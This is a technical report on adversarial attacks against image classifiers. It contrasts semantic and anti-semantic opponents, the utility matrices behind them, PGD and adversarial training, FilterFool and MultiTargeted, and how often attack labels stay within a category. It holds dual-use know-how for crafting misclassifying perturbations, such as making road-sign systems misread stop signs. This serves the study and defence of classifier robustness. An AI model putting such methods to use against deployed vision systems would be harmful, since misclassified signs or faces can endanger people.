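# Semantic and anti-semantic adversarial attacks on image classifiers

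## Adversarial attacks and the two meanings of "semantic"

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier give it a wrong label. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog. An attacker can add noise too faint for a person to notice and change the label to "cat" or "truck", depending on the noise. A plain count of mistakes treats these two wrong labels as equal, because each counts as one error.

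An attacker may value some wrong labels much more than others. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) point out in *Adversaries with Incentives* that an attacker who fears detection may prefer a mild error, because one car model mistaken for another is harder to spot than a car mistaken for a toaster oven. An attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible may prefer the second kind of error. Protecting a classifier against every possible wrong label lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, so a defender who knows which wrong labels the attacker wants can concentrate the protection there. Ehrenberg and colleagues call an attacker semantic if the wanted label is in the same broad category as the true one (dog to cat), and anti-semantic if it is in a different category (dog to truck).

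### What a classifier outputs

A neural network classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, giving values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) follows the usual practice of treating these values as probabilities, and the predicted label is the class with the largest one. Suppose a network with three classes gives the dog photograph logits of 4 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for truck. The probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the label is "dog". An attack succeeds if it makes another class's probability the largest, even by a small margin.

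The network can only output classes from its training data, so the dataset determines which mistakes are possible. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class, and groups the classes into 20 "superclasses" of five. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has 51,840 images of road signs in 43 classes (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012). The ImageNet recognition task has larger images and 1,000 classes.

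### The budget, the target and the search

Without a limit on the change, the attacker could simply swap the dog for a photograph of a truck. The perturbation budget sets that limit. The usual choice is the $L_\infty$ norm, which measures a perturbation $\delta$ by its single largest entry. The allowed perturbations then form a "ball" around the image:

$$\Delta = \{\delta : \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon\}$$

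Ehrenberg and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255. A computer normally stores each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8. A CIFAR image has 3,072 such values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours), and the attacker may change all of them at once.

The size of the budget matters. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, note that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniform grey, making it impossible to classify reliably. Carlini and Wagner, by contrast, fooled Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, one level out of 255. They also ran attacks under two other distances, the number of changed pixels ($L_0$) and the Euclidean length of the change ($L_2$), and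 they concede that no such metric matches human perception perfectly.

Attackers also differ in what they count as success. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a targeted attack as one in which the attacker chooses the wrong class, and an untargeted attack as one that may end in any wrong class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an untargeted attack on an image of a dog can succeed with any of nine labels, while a targeted attack needs one in particular. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. In their targeted experiments, they report results for the easiest target class, the hardest and a random one, because a single figure would not show how much the results vary.

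The standard way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It assumes a "white-box" attacker, who has the network's parameters and can compute its gradients. The untargeted version runs as follows:

1. Start from the image plus random noise within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the true label shrinks.
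3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge (this is the projection), and return to step 2.

As a formula, with $\theta$ for the network's parameters, $y$ for the true label and $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

In a targeted attack, the attacker raises the probability of the chosen label instead of lowering that of the true one. Ehrenberg and colleagues use 7 steps of 0.011 in training and 20 steps of 0.0039 in testing, with a budget of about 0.031. Both sets of steps total about 2.5 times the budget, enough to cross the ball from one side to the other.

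PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture from this that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. That is decent evidence, but NIST describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and failed against stronger ones. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded against it on every image. An accuracy measured under PGD is therefore best read as an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack could lower it.

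### Adversarial training and what it costs

Mądry and colleagues wrote attack and defence as one problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for each image. The outer part is the defence, which chooses the network's parameters to minimise this worst-case loss on average. Adversarial training approximates the solution by alternating between the two. For each batch of training images, the defender runs PGD against the current network, then updates the parameters using the perturbed images and their correct labels.

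This does not obviously work, since every update changes the network that the perturbations were meant to fool. Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, which guarantees for smooth functions that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's assumptions do not hold in practice, because real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore also rely on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

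Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the classifier labels correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an untargeted attack within the budget. When Ehrenberg and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 in the normal way, it reached 93.1% clean accuracy and 0.0% adversarial accuracy. Adversarial training raised adversarial accuracy to 45.5% but lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points, to 79.8%. It also took about five times as long, at 85 seconds per pass through the data instead of 17.5. NIST regards the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent, so it is worth asking whether the defender needs all of this protection.

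### An attacker who wants a particular error

The minimax formula treats every wrong label as equally good for the attacker. Road signs are a good counterexample. NIST cites an attack in which researchers defeated a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. An attacker who wants to disrupt traffic would gain more from some errors than from others. If a car's vision system labels a "stop" sign as "yield", the car may roll into a junction where it should have stopped. If the system confuses "no left turn" with "right turn only", the car doesn't turn left either way.

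Ehrenberg and colleagues describe this in terms of larger and smaller gains, but in most of their experiments each wrong label is worth either 1 or 0. The attacker in the example then gains from "yield" and gets nothing from any other misreading of the stop sign. They call an attacker who perturbs images to maximise its own gain a strategic opponent. The budget is the same as before, and only the table of gains (the utility matrix) differs. The saboteur is the special case in which every wrong label brings a gain.

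This calls for a third measure, strategic accuracy, which is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack by a stated strategic opponent. The opponent must be stated because a network has a separate strategic accuracy for each one, whereas it has only one adversarial accuracy for a fixed budget.

Ehrenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who relies on a guess about motives can guess wrong, whereas adversarial training covers every wrong label within the budget. They reply that adversarial training also rests on a guess, about the type and size of the perturbation, and gives no guarantee against an attacker who exceeds it. This is fair, but the guess about motives is less safe, because a larger perturbation is at least easier to see, while an attacker can change targets without leaving such a trace in the image.

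### Two uses of one word

Much of the literature instead uses "semantic attack" for an attack that changes what the picture shows. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) attacked a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into male and female. They used a generative model that redraws a face with adjustable attributes, such as age or eyeglasses, and searched over those attributes, rather than adding pixel noise, until the label flipped. In one of their examples, adding eyeglasses to a woman's face makes the classifier label her as male. The edit is easy to see, but it still counts as an attack because the picture looks natural and a human viewer would not be fooled.

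Recent papers use "semantic" in this sense. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) alter pose, expression, age or accessories to defeat face recognition. Their attack also has a budget, but it limits how far the attacker may move the generative model's internal code for the face. They keep the budget small enough that a person would still recognise the subject. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) counts colour, rotation and style among the "semantic attributes" that an attacker can manipulate.

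Ehrenberg and colleagues use "semantic" for the relation between the true label and the wrong one, as this report does. This sense doesn't depend on how the image was changed, and their own attacks use ordinary pixel noise within 8/255. The two senses are independent. If an attacker recolours a dog's coat until the classifier outputs "truck", the attack is semantic in its content but anti-semantic in its label. If faint noise makes the classifier output "cat" instead, the attack is semantic only in the label sense. The label sense isn't useful for Joshi and colleagues' face classifier, because it has two classes and therefore only one possible wrong label.

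Papers do not always keep these categories separate. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that visibly edits faces, also adds imperceptible pixel noise. The evidence was that its success dropped markedly under JPEG compression, which mainly affects such noise. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) comes close to using both senses of "semantic" at once. It places a semantic constraint on the content of its images, and one of its tests checks whether the predicted label still belongs to a broader "abstracted" label. An image whose predicted label falls outside the broader one would be roughly what Ehrenberg and colleagues call anti-semantic, although the paper's name for its images is "SemanticAEs", semantic adversarial examples.

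## Defining the two opponents and running their attacks

Both attacks require a list, drawn up beforehand, that puts every class $y$ into a category $S(y)$, a group of classes that the tester treats as the same kind of thing. The list determines whether "dog to cat" counts as a semantic error and which labels each opponent tries to produce, so every accuracy measured against the opponents depends on it.

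### Dividing the labels

Ehrenberg and colleagues divide CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles, and *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses the same two groups. For CIFAR-100, Ehrenberg and colleagues use the dataset's own 20 groups of five classes. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) also use these groups in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, where they study errors that cross from one group into another. Some of the groups are much more alike than others. Krizhevsky's list has two separate groups of vehicles, with buses in one and streetcars in the other, so a bus labelled "streetcar" counts as an anti-semantic error, just like a bus labelled "orchid".

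For GTSRB, Ehrenberg and colleagues split the 43 road signs into round and triangular ones. This roughly follows meaning, because signs that prohibit or command are mostly round and warning signs are triangular. But shape is also a visual feature, and an attack that stays within a category preserves it along with the sign's type, so either could explain a result on GTSRB. Their example of an error that benefits the attacker, "stop" to "yield", doesn't clearly fit this division, because a stop sign is octagonal and belongs to neither group, and a yield sign is triangular but not a warning.

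ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, so a tester can group the labels into broad or narrow categories. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) uses 11 groups, ranging from 59 labels (birds) to 172 (devices). Dogs (130 labels) and other mammals (88 labels) are separate groups. Misclassifying a dog as a cat therefore crosses groups, although the same error is the standard example of a semantic attack on CIFAR-10.

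The groups don't have to follow WordNet. Shamsabadi and colleagues mention a dataset of 365 kinds of scene in which 60 labels count as private and 305 as non-private. Ma and colleagues also allow custom groups based on the mistakes that matter most for the task. Custom groups are probably better for a defender who expects a particular attacker, because WordNet wasn't designed around attacks.

Leaving a look-alike class out of a category does more damage than including an unrelated one, because an opponent needs only one wanted label within reach. When the look-alike is left out, as streetcars are from the category containing buses, the anti-semantic opponent gains an easy label. Accuracy on buses then falls, however hard the other 94 labels are to reach. Including an unrelated class matters less, because it only adds a label that the semantic opponent can seldom reach. A poor division therefore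 tends to make the two opponents look more alike than they are. It also weakens the defence, since a defender who uses this list to prepare for semantic opponents won't protect buses against the label "streetcar".

Something similar seems to happen in the ImageNet groups. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested several ordinary attacks and found that the wrong label was outside the original group in roughly half of the cases or fewer. They attribute these departures to confusion between devices and containers, two groups that many people would struggle to separate. A graded score would avoid the sharp border between groups. For instance, Wu-Palmer similarity rates how close two words are in WordNet, and a language model can supply similar ratings. However, Ehrenberg and colleagues' definitions of the two opponents require a yes-or-no answer.

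### The utility matrices

With the list in hand, the tester can write down what each opponent wants. The utility matrix has a row for every true class and a column for every label that the classifier might output. An entry of 1 marks a wanted label:

$$u^{\text{sem}}(y,y') = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y' \in S(y) \text{ and } y' \neq y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$u^{\text{a-sem}}(y,y') = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y' \notin S(y)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

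The condition $y' \neq y$ puts zeros on the diagonal. Ehrenberg and colleagues leave it out of their formula for $u^{\text{sem}}$, but they assume elsewhere that the correct label brings no gain. Because $S(y)$ contains $y$, an opponent coded from the formula as printed already gains from a correctly labelled dog and has no reason to attack it.

The group sizes determine the number of wanted labels. In CIFAR-10, each of the six animal classes has the five other animals as wanted labels, and each of the four vehicle classes has the three other vehicles, which makes 6 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 42 in total.

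| Division | Semantic: wanted labels per class | Anti-semantic: wanted labels per class | Entries in $u^{\text{sem}}$ | Entries in $u^{\text{a-sem}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the 6 animals | 5 | 4 | 30 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, the 4 vehicles | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, all 10 classes | 3 or 5 | 4 or 6 | 42 | 48 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups of five | 4 | 95 | 400 | 9,500 |
| ImageNet, 11 groups | 58 to 171 | 828 to 941 | 102,876 | 896,124 |

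The comparison is fairly even on CIFAR-10, where the two opponents have 42 and 48 wanted entries, so the number of wanted labels is unlikely to explain a large difference in damage. In CIFAR-100, the anti-semantic opponent has about 24 times as many wanted labels as the semantic one, and lacks only 4 of the 99 that an untargeted attacker would accept. A comparison on CIFAR-100 therefore reflects both how hard each label is to reach and how many labels the opponent may try.

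Tables of this kind were in use before the two opponents were defined. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a cost matrix whose entries represent the harm each error does to whoever deploys the model. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023), a zero entry means that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause that error. Errors that harm the defender usually benefit the attacker, but a utility matrix records only the attacker's gain.

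### Other opponents, and what they might want

A semantic opponent doesn't have to want the whole category. The definition only requires that all the wanted labels lie inside it, so someone who wants dogs labelled "cat" and nothing else is a semantic opponent too. To vary the number of wanted labels, Ehrenberg and colleagues define the k-hot opponent, who has exactly $k$ of them for every true class:

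$$\sum_{y'} u(y,y') = k \quad \text{for every } y$$

There is no attack when $k = 0$, and the attacker is untargeted when $k = 9$ on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, $u^{\text{sem}}$ is 4-hot and $u^{\text{a-sem}}$ is 95-hot. On CIFAR-10, neither is $k$-hot for a fixed $k$ because the two categories differ in size.

There are $9^{10}$ different 1-hot opponents on CIFAR-10, about 3.5 billion. Of these, $5^6 \times 3^4$ (about 1.3 million) are semantic for every class and $4^6 \times 6^4$ (about 5.3 million) are anti-semantic for every class. Together they make up about 0.2% of the total. The rest are mixtures, such as an opponent that wants dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". A defender therefore needs a reason to expect either of the two opponents in this report.

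A preference-order opponent ranks the classes and gains whenever the label moves up the ranking. Ehrenberg and colleagues give the examples of a seller whose photographs of second-hand goods go through a classifier that judges quality, and an employee who tries to pass a face-recognition check as a colleague with higher clearance. In CIFAR-10, the lowest class has nine wanted labels and the highest has none, so 45 of the 90 off-diagonal entries are 1. The full matrices $u^{\text{sem}}$ and $u^{\text{a-sem}}$ are symmetric, so an opponent who wants dogs labelled "cat" also wants cats labelled "dog". A preference-order opponent gains in only one direction, since the seller has no use for a good item that looks worn. If the classifier has underrated an item, the seller's attack may correct the mistake, but a 0-1 matrix with a zero diagonal does not record that gain.

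Ehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the semantic opponent wants to avoid detection and the anti-semantic opponent wants to do harm. They propose no motive for k-hot opponents, which they use to cover the range between no attack and the untargeted one. The first motive makes sense only if somebody checks the labels, because the pixel noise is equally faint in both cases. The second fits an example from Ma and colleagues, in which a driving system that mistakes a pedestrian for a car is far more dangerous than one that mistakes a car for a bus. But errors within a category can also be dangerous, such as labelling a stop sign "yield". Anti-semantic attackers can also be harmless. P-FGSM, a 2019 attack that Shamsabadi and colleagues describe, changes a photograph of a private scene so that a classifier gives it a non-private label, and the attacker may simply be the photograph's owner.

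### One matrix for a whole set

A defender who expects a semantic opponent will rarely know exactly which labels that opponent wants. In CIFAR-10, the opponent could choose any of the $2^{42}$ subsets of the 42 entries, about 4.4 trillion. Ehrenberg and colleagues argue that the defender can prepare for $u^{\text{sem}}$ alone, because every semantic matrix $u$ satisfies $u \le u^{\text{sem}}$ entry by entry.

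For a fixed classifier, any perturbation within the budget that turns a dog into a cat satisfies both an opponent who wants only "dog to cat" and the opponent behind $u^{\text{sem}}$, who wants every other animal as well. The broad opponent can therefore win on every image where the narrow one can, so accuracy against $u^{\text{sem}}$ is a lower bound on accuracy against all 4.4 trillion such opponents. The argument also covers opponents who weight labels between 0 and 1, since their entries are still at most 1. The same holds for $u^{\text{a-sem}}$. The two matrices sum to the matrix of the untargeted attacker, which is why adversarial training protects against all these opponents at once.

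But the argument has a gap. Ehrenberg and colleagues define the opponent's attack as the perturbation with the highest gain:

$$\delta_u = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; u(y, f(x+\delta))$$

Suppose that, for one image of a dog, no allowed perturbation makes the classifier answer with another animal, but one makes it answer "truck". Both semantic opponents then gain exactly zero from every allowed perturbation, so the formula lets them choose any of them. If the narrow opponent applies the perturbation that produces "truck" and the broad one leaves the image alone, the classifier makes a mistake against the narrow opponent only. That mistake lowers the measured accuracy even though neither opponent gained from it, and the floor no longer holds.

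The gap closes if an opponent who cannot reach any wanted label leaves the image unchanged. An image then counts as an error only if the classifier already got it wrong or the attack reached a wanted label. If either condition holds for the narrow opponent, it also holds for the broad one. Ehrenberg and colleagues state this rule only for an opponent with no wanted labels. For other opponents, they write that they are free to choose what to do when the attack fails, and in one experiment they keep the noise from the failed attempt on the most valuable label.

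That experiment indicates how much the choice matters. For each CIFAR-10 class, the opponent had two wanted labels of unequal value, one easy to reach (cat to dog) and one hard (cat to truck). The attack tried the more valuable label first, then the other if that failed. A single network kept 64.8% accuracy when the easy label was the more valuable one and 54.7% when the hard one was, although the order should make almost no difference to accuracy because the attack tries both labels before giving up.

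The ten points most likely come from the fallback. When both attempts fail, the noise stays on the image, and noise aimed at "truck" may push the image to a third label. Against the 0-1 matrix for the same two labels, which should cover both versions, the network kept 66.0%, so this opponent did less damage than one of the versions it should cover. The argument is therefore sound in theory, but the floor it implies holds only if the tester's code follows the rule.

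Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by counting an image as lost only when the attack produces its target label, so accidental errors aren't counted. The two measures can differ widely. When Ehrenberg and colleagues ran random 1-hot attacks on an adversarially trained network, only 54.2% of the wrong labels were the ones the opponent wanted, although the share rose to 85.8% for opponents with three wanted labels. Some of the other errors may not come from misdirected noise, because this kind of network mislabels about a fifth of images without an attack. A strategic accuracy of 70% therefore doesn't mean that the opponent got a label it wanted on the other 30%.

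### From the matrix to an attack

The untargeted attack lowers the probability of the true label and doesn't care what replaces it. Ehrenberg and colleagues turn this round for a strategic opponent. They collect the wanted labels for the image's true class in a set $T$ and raise the highest probability among them:

$$\hat\delta_u = \arg\max_{\delta} \; \max_{y' \in T} \; \hat p(y' \mid x+\delta)$$

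The attack uses the same projected gradient descent as before, with the same budget, 7 steps in training and 20 in evaluation. Only the objective differs. Before each step, the attacker finds the label in $T$ with the highest probability, then changes the pixel values to raise that probability. The targeted label can therefore change from one step to the next.

The dog photograph from the start of this report, with probabilities of 0.72 for dog, 0.27 for cat and 0.01 for truck, shows what the new objective changes. In the untargeted attack, the gradient of the cross-entropy pushes each wrong logit up in proportion to its current probability, so it pushes "cat" far harder than "truck". An anti-semantic opponent has only "truck" in $T$. Its gradient pushes "truck" up and both "dog" and "cat" down, since "truck" must beat both to win. The semantic opponent has only "cat" in $T$, and its attack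 on this image hardly differs from the untargeted one.

An attack can give a wanted label a high probability and still fail, because an unwanted label may have a higher one. For preference-order opponents, Ehrenberg and colleagues found it better to subtract the highest probability among all the other labels, including the true one, from the wanted label's probability. The difference is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded, so it guides the search toward what the opponent wants.

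*Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) runs a similar pair of attacks on a classifier that first picks a coarse label ("vehicle") and then a fine one within it. One attack stops when the coarse label changes, and the other stops when the fine label changes but the coarse label doesn't. The loss uses relevance scores instead of probabilities. These scores trace an output back to the parts of the image that produced it.

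### FilterFool, an earlier anti-semantic attack

Shamsabadi and colleagues had built an attack that leaves the category four years before Ehrenberg and colleagues gave the idea its name. Their attack, FilterFool, disguises the perturbation as an ordinary photo filter, such as a gamma correction or a sharpening of details. A small neural network produces the perturbation, and its loss has two parts. The first keeps the result close to what the real filter would give. The second concerns the label, with $z_i$ for the logit of label $i$ and $S(y)$ for the group of the label that the classifier gave to the original image:

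$$L = \sum_{i \in S(y)} \max(z_i, 0) \; - \max_{i \notin S(y)} z_i$$

To reduce this loss, the network has to lower every positive logit in the original group and raise the strongest logit outside it. For a photograph of a dog, this means lowering all 130 dog labels at once. The multi-target attack of Ehrenberg and colleagues has no separate term for the original group, and lowers those labels only because the probabilities have to add up to 1. FilterFool runs until the label has changed and the filter looks right, or until it reaches 3,000 rounds. Shamsabadi and colleagues call their objective the "semantic adversarial loss", although it produces what this report calls anti-semantic errors.

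Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FilterFool on 3,000 ImageNet photographs against a normally trained ResNet50. The Basic Iterative Method, an untargeted attack close to PGD, changed the label of every image but gave only 40.5% of them a label outside their original group. FilterFool did so for between 99.9% and 100%, depending on the filter. FilterFool has no fixed limit per pixel and makes larger changes than the bounded attacks, so the two results are not for the same size of change. Still, the objective seems to matter more than the size of the change, because the Basic Iterative Method moved 96.9% of images out of their group when it was aimed at the least likely label, which usually belongs to another group.

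FilterFool's advantage over the simpler least-likely attack appears when the test looks at the ten likeliest labels instead of only the first. Under this stricter test, FilterFool's success rate fell only to 95%, while the least-likely attack's fell to 58%. This is expected, since FilterFool's loss pushes down the whole group. The difference matters to an attacker if a person or a second program reads more than the top label.

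### Checking the order of the results

After running the attacks, the tester can compare their results as a check. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, including any that a semantic or anti-semantic opponent wants. If every attack found the best perturbation available, neither restricted attack could reduce accuracy more than the untargeted one.

Ehrenberg and colleagues report a clear violation of this rule. A normally trained VGG, an older type of image network, kept 15.4% accuracy on GTSRB under the untargeted attack and only 5.8% under the semantic one. The test set has 12,630 images, so the semantic attack succeeded and the untargeted attack failed on at least 1,200 of them. The anti-semantic attack was also slightly stronger than the untargeted one, leaving 14.6% accuracy. The treatment of failed attempts cannot explain these results, because any wrong label counts as a success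 for the untargeted attacker. A smaller violation occurs on CIFAR-10, where a VGG trained against anti-semantic opponents kept 25% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 23.8% under the semantic one. Ehrenberg and colleagues explain neither case, but the untargeted search must have failed to find the best perturbation.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) shows how this can happen even with a very simple classifier. In its example, the "image" is a single number, and the classifier must choose among three classes, of which class 0 is correct. Moving the number left eventually lets class 2 overtake class 0, while moving it right brings class 1 closer to class 0 but not past it within the attacker's budget. An attack that raises the score of whichever wrong class is ahead goes left or right depending on its random starting point.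 If it starts in the right half, it moves towards class 1, reaches the edge of the budget and fails. Each start has a 50% chance of success, so at least one of two starts succeeds 75% of the time. Running two attacks, one aimed at each wrong class, finds a misclassification every time.

Gowal and colleagues call the second method MultiTargeted. They prove that it always finds the best perturbation for a linear classifier, provided it runs at least once for every wrong class and the set of allowed perturbations is convex. The difference between two particular logits is then linear, so it has no local maximum below the global one, whereas the maximum of several linear functions can. In a million random linear classifiers with three classes, the ordinary attack with two starts found 96.16% of the possible errors. It found 92.39% when the allowed perturbations could reach only one wrong class.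 This lower rate matters for testing because good classifiers leave few wrong classes within reach.

The proof does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues can construct cases in which the ordinary attack is stronger. In practice, MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%, then the lowest figure on the network's public leaderboard.

The multi-target attack of Ehrenberg and colleagues also pushes toward whichever label currently scores highest, though only among those in $T$, so it can fail in the same way and its accuracies are also upper bounds. The risk should grow with the number of wanted labels. The anti-semantic opponent on CIFAR-100 has 95, so its result is the most doubtful. The remedy is to target each wanted label separately and count the image as successfully attacked if any attempt succeeds. Ma and colleagues do this for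 labels outside the image's category. They run a full targeted PGD attack toward each one in turn, from a new random start each time, and stop at the first success.

They applied it to an adversarially trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 and measured how often the predicted label stayed in the right category. The rate was 37.80% under the untargeted attack with 20 steps and 37.02% with 200 steps, so ten times as many steps made almost no difference. Attacking one label at a time, with 20 steps each, lowered the rate to 24.60%. Most of that drop probably comes from aiming for labels outside the category, which the untargeted attack did not do, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from the benefit of making separate attempts.

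The untargeted attack, the weaker test, also ranked two defences in the wrong order. Ma and colleagues had trained a second network on attacks aimed at random labels outside the category. It did better than the first network under the untargeted attack, with 41.30% of labels in the right category, but worse under the one-by-one attack, with only 22.10%.

Trying each label separately takes a lot of compute. With 95 labels and 20 steps per label, a robust image can take 1,900 steps, and Ma and colleagues ran this attack on only 1,000 test images. Gowal and colleagues suggest trying only the wrong labels with the highest logits. This shortcut is unnecessary on CIFAR-10 because neither opponent has more than six wanted labels for any class.

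Changing the loss function is another way to catch missed errors. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared three common losses and found none reliable on its own. Switching from cross-entropy to a second loss partway through the attack lowered accuracy by a further 1.05 or 1.39 points on average, depending on the second loss. Gaps of this size could explain the small violation on CIFAR-10, but the 9.6-point violation on GTSRB is far larger and suggests that the search failed badly on that network.

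Testers can correct the untargeted accuracy without running a new attack. Every error that a restricted attack finds also counts as an error for the untargeted attacker, so they can pool the results and report the lowest accuracy. The adversarial accuracy of the normally trained VGG on GTSRB is therefore at most 5.8%, not 15.4%. For the adversarially trained VGG on the same data, accuracy is lowest under the untargeted attack, as it should be, at 43.8%, compared with 47.2% under the semantic attack and 63.2% under the anti-semantic one. This order does not prove that any of the three attacks found every error, but it removes the most obvious reason to distrust the comparison.

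## Where ordinary attacks land

An untargeted attack may produce some wrong labels far more often than others. Ehrenberg and colleagues treat semantic opponents as the hard set because, in their experiments, untargeted attacks tended to change the label to another in the same category. If that is generally true, a semantic opponent does roughly what an untargeted attacker would do anyway. Testers can check this by running the untargeted attack and, for the images on which it succeeds, calculating what share of the new labels lie in $S(y)$.

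The share means little on its own, because a large category catches many labels by accident. If all $K-1$ wrong labels were equally likely, the expected share would be

$$p_{\text{chance}}(y) = \frac{|S(y)|-1}{K-1}$$

On CIFAR-10, a wrong label chosen at random stays in the original category with probability 5/9 (55.6%) for an animal and 3/9 (33.3%) for a vehicle, or 46.7% over all ten classes. An attack that kept half of the labels in their category would therefore show almost no preference for that category. On CIFAR-100, where each category has five classes, the probability is only 4.0%, so the same result would be strong evidence of a preference.

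### A count on ImageNet

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, made a count of this kind with seven networks: five convolutional ones, from AlexNet to DenseNet-121, and two vision transformers, a newer design. They kept only the 19,025 validation images that all seven networks labelled correctly, and attacked them with PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's attack. They looked for transfer, where an image made to fool one network also fools another. Across the 42 ordered pairs of networks, the two attacks could have produced about 1.6 million transfers. They produced 289,244, about 18%.

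For each transfer, Ozbulak and colleagues checked whether the second network's wrong label belonged to the same WordNet collection as the true label. The chance column below shows the formula's result for their class counts.

| Collection | Classes | Chance of staying | Share that stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 40.9% | 90.0% |
| Artefacts | 522 | 52.2% | 89.3% |
| Canines | 130 | 12.9% | 84.6% |
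| Devices | 125 | 12.4% | 33.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 5.8% | 71.4% |
| Clothing | 49 | 4.8% | 38.8% |
| Insects | 27 | 2.6% | 56.9% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 2.5% | 38.6% |
| Felines | 13 | 1.2% | 51.3% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.1% | 1.6% |

A far larger share of canines than felines stayed in their own collection. Relative to chance, the order reverses, because felines stayed about 43 times as often as an even spread would predict and canines about 6.5 times. But ratios favor small collections, since a collection with a chance rate of 40.9% cannot exceed that rate by much more than a factor of two, so it is safer to report both the share and the ratio.

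The effect is weaker for artefacts, at least below the top level. Canines and devices have almost the same number of classes, but 84.6% of canine labels stayed in their group, compared with 33.7% of device labels. Mechanisms were hardly above chance, with 45 of 2,814 staying. Device labels probably stayed less often because WordNet groups devices by use, so the group includes weapons, machines and musical instruments, which don't look alike. Vehicles are an exception, since 56.2% of their labels stayed against a chance rate of 6.5%. The weaker effect for artefacts may therefore be less of a concern for CIFAR-10, whose only artefacts are vehicles.

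Ozbulak and colleagues also compared each new label with the second network's ranking for the unchanged image. In 71.1% of the transfers, it was already among the top five. The true label holds first place, so four of the 999 wrong labels account for 71.1% of the errors, where an even spread would give them 0.4%. (Their text puts the count at 215,717, which would be 74.6%. A count of 205,717 fits the percentage, so one digit is probably wrong.)

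### How the ImageNet images were made

The attacks behind these errors were targeted. Ozbulak and colleagues call the errors untargeted only in the sense that any wrong label from the other networks counted. The images came from an earlier project, which *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) describes in more detail. For each image, the researchers picked a random wrong class and ran the attack toward it, with 50 steps for PGD. If the attack failed, they picked another class, up to five times.

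This makes the result for dogs more surprising. A random target for a photograph of a dog is another canine only about 13% of the time, so most of these attacks were pushing toward something that isn't a dog, yet the second network usually still output a dog label. But because the attacks were targeted and the count uses the second network's labels, it doesn't test the claim, which is about which label an untargeted attack produces on the network it was run against.

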